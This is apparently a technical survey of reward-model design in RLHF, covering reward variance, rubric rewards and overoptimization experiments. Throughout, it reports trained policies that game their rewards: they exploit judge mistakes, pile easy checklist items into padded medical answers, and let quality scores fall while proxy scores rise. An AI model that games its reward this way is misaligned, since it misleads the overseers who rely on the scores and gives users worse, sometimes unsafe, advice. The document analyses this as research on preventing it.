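*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* reports that on QA-FEEDBACK, reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness. This is evidence against the idea that component reward models resist exploitation because their labels are cleaner. If that were the reason, more accurate reward models should produce better policies.

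The reward models that scored the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models under test, so they make a poor gold standard. If they were trained on the same labels, they probably shared mistakes with the most accurate models under test, but that should have favoured the policies trained with those models, which the paper ranks lower. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers looked for the best result across many reward models, and if the scores are noisy, the winner is more likely to be one of the many moderately accurate models than the single most accurate one.

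The researchers explain this by saying that highly accurate reward models overfit. But they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted model should do worse. They also stopped training when the policy had moved a set distance from its starting model, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens past the peak.

A better explanation may be that accuracy measures only how a reward model ranks answers, while a policy also needs the scores to be far enough apart. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward among the answers a policy is likely to write to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives a correct answer 0.51 and an incorrect one 0.49. It ranks them perfectly, but the policy gets almost no signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows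 at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer.

They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with reward models on a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. Training with it raised the gold reward more slowly than training with reward models that had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 but were only about 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

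These results concern speed, but the reward model's accuracy still affected how much it was exploited. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less movement from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, not their spread, so Go and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a problem caused by the spread.

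When a reward model scores each segment +1 or −1, its scores vary less once most segments pass, so a narrow reward model gives a weaker training signal as its error becomes rare. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models makes it less likely that the total reward varies too little, which supports using several reward models, whether or not they are narrow.

Reward variance explains only part of the QA-FEEDBACK results. For relevance, the reward model that trained the best small policy gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one, as the theory predicts, but for factuality, the best reward model gave less varied rewards. Neither comparison is a proper test, because the paper doesn't put the reward models on a common scale or clearly separate variation among answers to the same question from other variation.

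### When reward errors help

Accuracy also counts every mistake as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes are harmless and some even speed up learning. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

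A reward model's error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because the effect scales with the answer's probability. An error is also usually harmless if the answer still scores below average, because training makes that answer less probable anyway.

The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.284 and the best answer's at only 0.016. The policy moves towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

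Component rewards can create many mediocre answers of this kind, because an answer earns credit for each error it avoids. Shang and colleagues tested a similar case by training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the policy followed, and the other gave 1 only if it followed both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with one much easier instruction, however, the policy learned both with partial credit and failed to with the all-or-nothing reward, so how easy each instruction is at the start doesn't fully determine which reward works better.

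This failure resembles the one in Li and colleagues' model but has a different cause. In that model, the easy action has the highest total reward, so more training can't help. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, following both instructions has the highest reward, but the policy gets stuck before it learns to do so.

Shang and colleagues also used the theory to improve how developers test reward models. Their modified accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models, it usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 for every policy in their main experiment. A component's accuracy on existing answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will train a policy.

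### An experiment that would isolate narrowness

To find out whether narrowness itself helps, researchers could build a gold reward from known parts:

G = G_relevance + G_factuality + G_completeness

Each part would come from a large trusted model or from careful human labelling. The researchers would then train policies on three proxies:

| Proxy | Training labels |
|---|---|
| One large holistic model | The total, G |
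| Three small component models, summed | One part of G for each model |
| Three small holistic models, summed | G, with different answers for each model |

The third proxy is needed because adding up several models can reduce noise even if none of them is narrow. All three proxies should have the same total number of parameters, start from the same kind of network and use the same number of labels. Each should give its reward once, at the end of the answer, so that reward density can't affect the result.

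The researchers would continue reinforcement learning until well after the gold reward peaks, repeat each run several times, and fit Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula for the gold reward. If narrowness makes a reward model harder to overoptimize, the gain should decline more slowly with the component models than with the three small holistic models, which would appear as a lower coefficient b. The early gain, measured by coefficient a, should not be so much smaller that it cancels the benefit.

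A second version could add a quality such as clarity to G but give the component models no labels for it. The holistic models would still learn about clarity from the total, so the comparison would measure the harm from leaving a quality out of the list. Repeating both versions with a reward after every sentence would show whether denser rewards change the result.

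## What happens when many narrow criteria are summed

Fine-grained RLHF uses the same three error types for every question. Rubric rewards extend this idea by giving each prompt its own checklist, often with 20 to 30 criteria, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each one. Researchers have trained policies on the same checklists scored in different ways, which comes close to a direct comparison of narrow and holistic rewards.

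### From three error types to a checklist

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

Here cₖ is the k-th criterion for prompt x, wₖ is its weight, and s is the judge's score for answer y on that criterion. The score is usually 1 or 0, and developers usually divide the sum by the total weight.

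One rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) scores answers to a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points, not committing to a single diagnosis earns 9, and describing whiplash or muscle strain earns 7. Repeating the user's own statement that the pain followed a car accident earns 8.

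With a rubric, developers don't need error labels or a separate reward model for each error type. A general-purpose language model takes the text of each criterion as input, much as Sparrow's classifier took the text of a rule. Whoever wrote the rubric, often another language model, sets the weights, whereas in Go and colleagues' compositional models the weights are fitted to human preferences.

The policy also receives a single total for the whole answer rather than a reward for each segment. Each criterion counts only once toward that total, so splitting sentences or repeating safe ones does not raise it. But an answer that covers more items can still score higher.

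Most criteria reward an answer for including something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that ask for a fact, a safety warning or a style carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, including 3.6% for those that require the judge to check whether the answer is correct.

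Such a rubric resembles Wu and colleagues' completeness reward split into many parts, with little to replace their relevance and factuality models. It also lacks the general quality comparison that Meta included in its factuality reward to discourage padding.

The policy's prompt doesn't include the rubric during training, which probably encourages the policy to cover more points. Mahmoud and colleagues found that an untrained policy earned a reward of about 0.25 on medical questions, as scored by a panel of strong judges, and 0.75 when they put the criteria in its prompt. Much of the shortfall therefore came from not having the criteria, and without them, mentioning more things is a sensible way to try to satisfy them.

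### Criteria that the judge passes by mistake

A rubric reward can fail because the judge gives credit for things the answer doesn't contain. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions. In each domain, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers on the same criteria, but its grades were not used in training.

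Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training verifier now passed but had not passed at the previous check. They then computed

exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly passed criteria)

If the newly passed criteria have a total weight of 50 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 20, the exploitation rate is 40%.

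| Training verifier | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker verifier, most of the policy's late gains were not real by the panel's standard. The rate also rose by about 25 points in medicine when the researchers trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the problem was not limited to small models.

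Because the exploitation rate is a share, it can rise either when the policy collects more false passes or when it makes fewer real improvements while false passes continue at the same pace. A higher rate also doesn't show that the whole answer has become worse. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and was still 0.360 near the end.

HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, shows a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain as the policy became overoptimized. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger verifier, the score reached 0.319 and roughly levelled off, ending at 0.316.

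The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of the 53,447 cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general topic match instead of the specific claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

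### Faults that no criterion covers

Even a perfect judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric leaves out. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia still gets the full reward.

One way to repair a rubric is to have a language model write poor answers that satisfy every criterion, then revise the rubric to catch them. Rubrics repaired this way identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Most of the gain disappeared when the model wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

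To separate the rubric's omissions from the training verifier's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues had the reference panel compare whole answers from the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

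| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, which fits a reward made mostly of criteria that check whether an answer includes something. During training, the share of these criteria that the policy met, weighted by importance, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on criteria that check for the absence of faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

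The rating for factual correctness seems to have fallen mainly because the policy made more claims, and so more errors. The panel's instructions based the rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer therefore gets a lower rating even if the same share of its claims is false. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of false claims hardly changed (−0.01).

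The instructions also told the panel to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long list with several errors. These preferences are reasonable for medical advice, but they make the panel less neutral than "rubric-free" suggests. On HealthBench prompts, where the answers grew less, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the pairs with a clear winner.

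A better verifier reduced the decline in the overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by about 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by about 1 point with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, and their evidence that presence criteria caused the remaining decline is correlational. They did not try changing the criteria or how the reward combined them.

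### Why a policy pursues the easy criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* varied how the reward combined the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using Doubao-mini as the judge, and scored its medical answers on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each prompt, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear instead of burying it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

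After training on summed criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be too wordy or unclear.

The size of the fall depends on which model grades the answers. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19.3 according to GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8.2 according to Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels nearly as well as the physicians agreed with one another (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65).

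The researchers' explanation starts from the expected reward. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ and all criteria are positive, the expected reward is

Σᵢ (wᵢ / W) · pᵢ

where W is the total weight. Raising pᵢ by a given amount always earns the same reward, however hard it is to do and whatever else the answer gets wrong.

Suppose two criteria each have a tenth of the total weight. One requires the right decision about emergency care, which the policy makes 10% of the time. The other requires a reminder to drink fluids, which the policy includes 20% of the time. Including the reminder 90% of the time would raise the expected reward by 0.07. An equal improvement in the medical decision would raise it by the same amount, but would require clinical reasoning that the policy may not have. The reminder is easier to learn, and under additive aggregation its reward can compensate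 for a wrong decision.

Suppose instead that the reward counts the two criteria only when an answer meets both. If they are independent, they contribute 0.2 · p₁ · p₂ to the expected reward, and the same increase in reminders adds only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014. Once the reminders are common, improving the decision adds almost twice as much as it would under the sum. The drawback is that improving the decision adds less than it would under the sum at the start, when both are rare.

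The argument concerns what the reward favours and doesn't prove what GRPO will learn. To test it before any training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Criteria summed | Groups must hold together | Whole list judged at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
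| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing shouldn't affect quality, so changes of about one point are probably noise. Adding a bare mention clearly raised the summed reward, while deleting the key advice barely lowered it. A policy could therefore increase its reward by making both edits, even though they make the answer worse.

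Deleting the key advice lowered the score only slightly under all three methods, though, so compensation can't be the whole explanation. A possible reason for the small drop is that few groups were complete to begin with, and the deletion can't lower the score of a group that already fails.

When the criteria were summed, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, about three times as much as merely naming an item. A policy can therefore exploit such a reward without writing empty text, by adding text that looks useful but that the user didn't need.

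### Scoring the same criteria together

For the training comparison, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the judge scored them. In one version, the judge read the whole list and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. In another, it checked groups of criteria, and a group counted only if all its criteria held. The table also includes versions that kept the sum but changed something else. The results are averages over three training runs:

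| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria summed | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Whole list judged at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Groups must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
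| Sum, with a KL penalty of β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Sum, with one added criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |

Judging the whole list at once recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness, and grouping recovered 32%. Both methods also had higher coverage than the sum. With GPT-5.6-luna as the grader, the recoveries were similar, at 37% and 41%. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, judging the whole list at once recovered more than half of the loss.

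These results are evidence against summing narrow scores, but whole-list scoring also lets the judge respond to faults that aren't on the list. The edit test suggests that it did, because recommending an unnecessary test lowered the whole-list score by 4.5 points, although no criterion forbade it. Some of the recovery may therefore come from standards the judge applies beyond the list.

Grouping tests compensation more cleanly because the judge still answers yes or no about the listed criteria. Grouping recovered slightly less, and its three runs varied more.

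Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, while whole-list scoring recovered much more of it with answers nearly as long as those produced with summed rewards. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment didn't test what happens at the original length.

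The strong KL penalty preserved most of the appropriateness but only a third of the coverage gain. At β = 0.01, appropriateness was 27.9 and coverage only 27.7, so the weaker penalty lost most of the coverage gain without preventing the drop in appropriateness.

Changing the weights didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria, gave no weight to duplicates and formatting, and added a small penalty for needless tests, but appropriateness stayed about the same, at 25.3. A larger weight raises the reward for meeting a hard criterion, but the model can still make up for failing it by meeting other criteria, and the easy ones are still easy to meet.

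Adding one criterion helped almost as much as grouping. It required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the sum and from 36.7 to 44.1 with whole-list scoring, so the two changes together recovered nearly two thirds of the loss. This supports both explanations, since part of the damage came from summing the criteria and part from leaving something out. But the added criterion covers almost the same things as the physician criteria, so the appropriateness score is no longer an independent check on that policy.

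The researchers' own method, ProRubric, combines two to five rewritten groups of criteria, each with a condition that makes the group fail. It reached 36.8 for appropriateness, about the same as whole-list scoring. It still sums the groups, so a policy can make up for failing one by passing another.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for tasks that combine images and text. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward. The method beat training on correct answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the judge checked the criteria, so the gain can't be credited only to the rule.

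### Where the summed reward did better

The case against summing is strongest in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. Two judges compared answers from the trained and untrained models without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. The table gives the share of pairs the untrained model won, counting only pairs in which the judge had a clear preference. For the last column, DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked each answer against the same four general criteria in every domain, such as whether it included only helpful material.

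| Domain | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, the summed reward clearly improved the answers. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy, though GPT-5.6-luna preferred it only slightly, by 99 pairs to 81 with 114 undecided.

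In science, the judges DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna reached nearly opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, but at most 1% of the trained answers it preferred passed its check for unnecessary or repeated material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. When comparing whole answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro favored the more complete ones despite their length and GPT-5.6-luna did not, and a user might reasonably agree with either.

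This also reveals a weakness in the appropriateness measure used across the four domains, which averages four narrow scores. If completeness can make up for padding in a reader's overall judgement, scoring padding separately exaggerates its harm. The physician criteria are a better standard for medicine because someone seeking urgent advice has a practical reason to want it stated clearly.

Whole-list scoring recovered about three quarters of the small loss in dialogue, but in science neither it nor grouping recovered more than 3.2 of the roughly 11 points lost. Science criteria tend to require substantive steps, such as deriving a particular quantity, and just naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. The policy still increased its reward by adding material, but that material had to be substantive.

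The four domains differ in their rubrics as well as their subjects. The science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and include negative weights, while the others average 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, and the researchers don't know why writing improved.

### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the rubric's criteria during training would make those shortcuts harder to learn. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers on other benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's grades gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's gave the gold score.

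In medicine, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same overoptimization curve for holistic rewards, so dividing a reward into many criteria doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization. But the gold judge used the same benchmark criteria as the proxy judge, so the gap measures mistakes in applying the criteria, not what they leave out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, the HealthBench score also fell when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge but stayed near its peak when GPT-OSS-120B was. A better training judge might therefore have prevented much of the decline in Yang and colleagues' experiment too, but they did not test one.

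Their method removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All the answers to a prompt face the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The table gives the best gold score and the average late in training:

| Criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
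| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. It slowed the later decline in both, but the science score still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse late average than removing none.

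The method doesn't remove compensation, because the reward still sums the criteria that remain. Before GRPO standardizes the rewards, an answer's average advantage is simply 1 − f times its usual value, where f is the fraction removed. What changes is the noise, with variance

f(1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ² · δₖ²

where δₖ is the difference between the answer's score on criterion k and the group's average score on it. Suppose one answer leads its group by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 5, but its standard deviation is 5 for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second. The policy gets a steadier signal for broad improvement than for satisfying one valuable criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

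Removing criteria at random works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the shortcut. Removing similar criteria together gave higher gold scores than removing them independently, in both domains and at all three model sizes tested. This suggests that repeated criteria are part of the problem, since summing them rewards the same behaviour several times.

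Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers to the same prompt differed most had the opposite effect. In medicine, the late gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the unchanged reward. These criteria give the policy the clearest signal, but they may also be the ones it is learning to exploit.

Each of these comparisons uses one training run per setting. In science, every answer from the policy trained without dropout reached the length limit late in training, so some of its lost score may come from answers being cut off.
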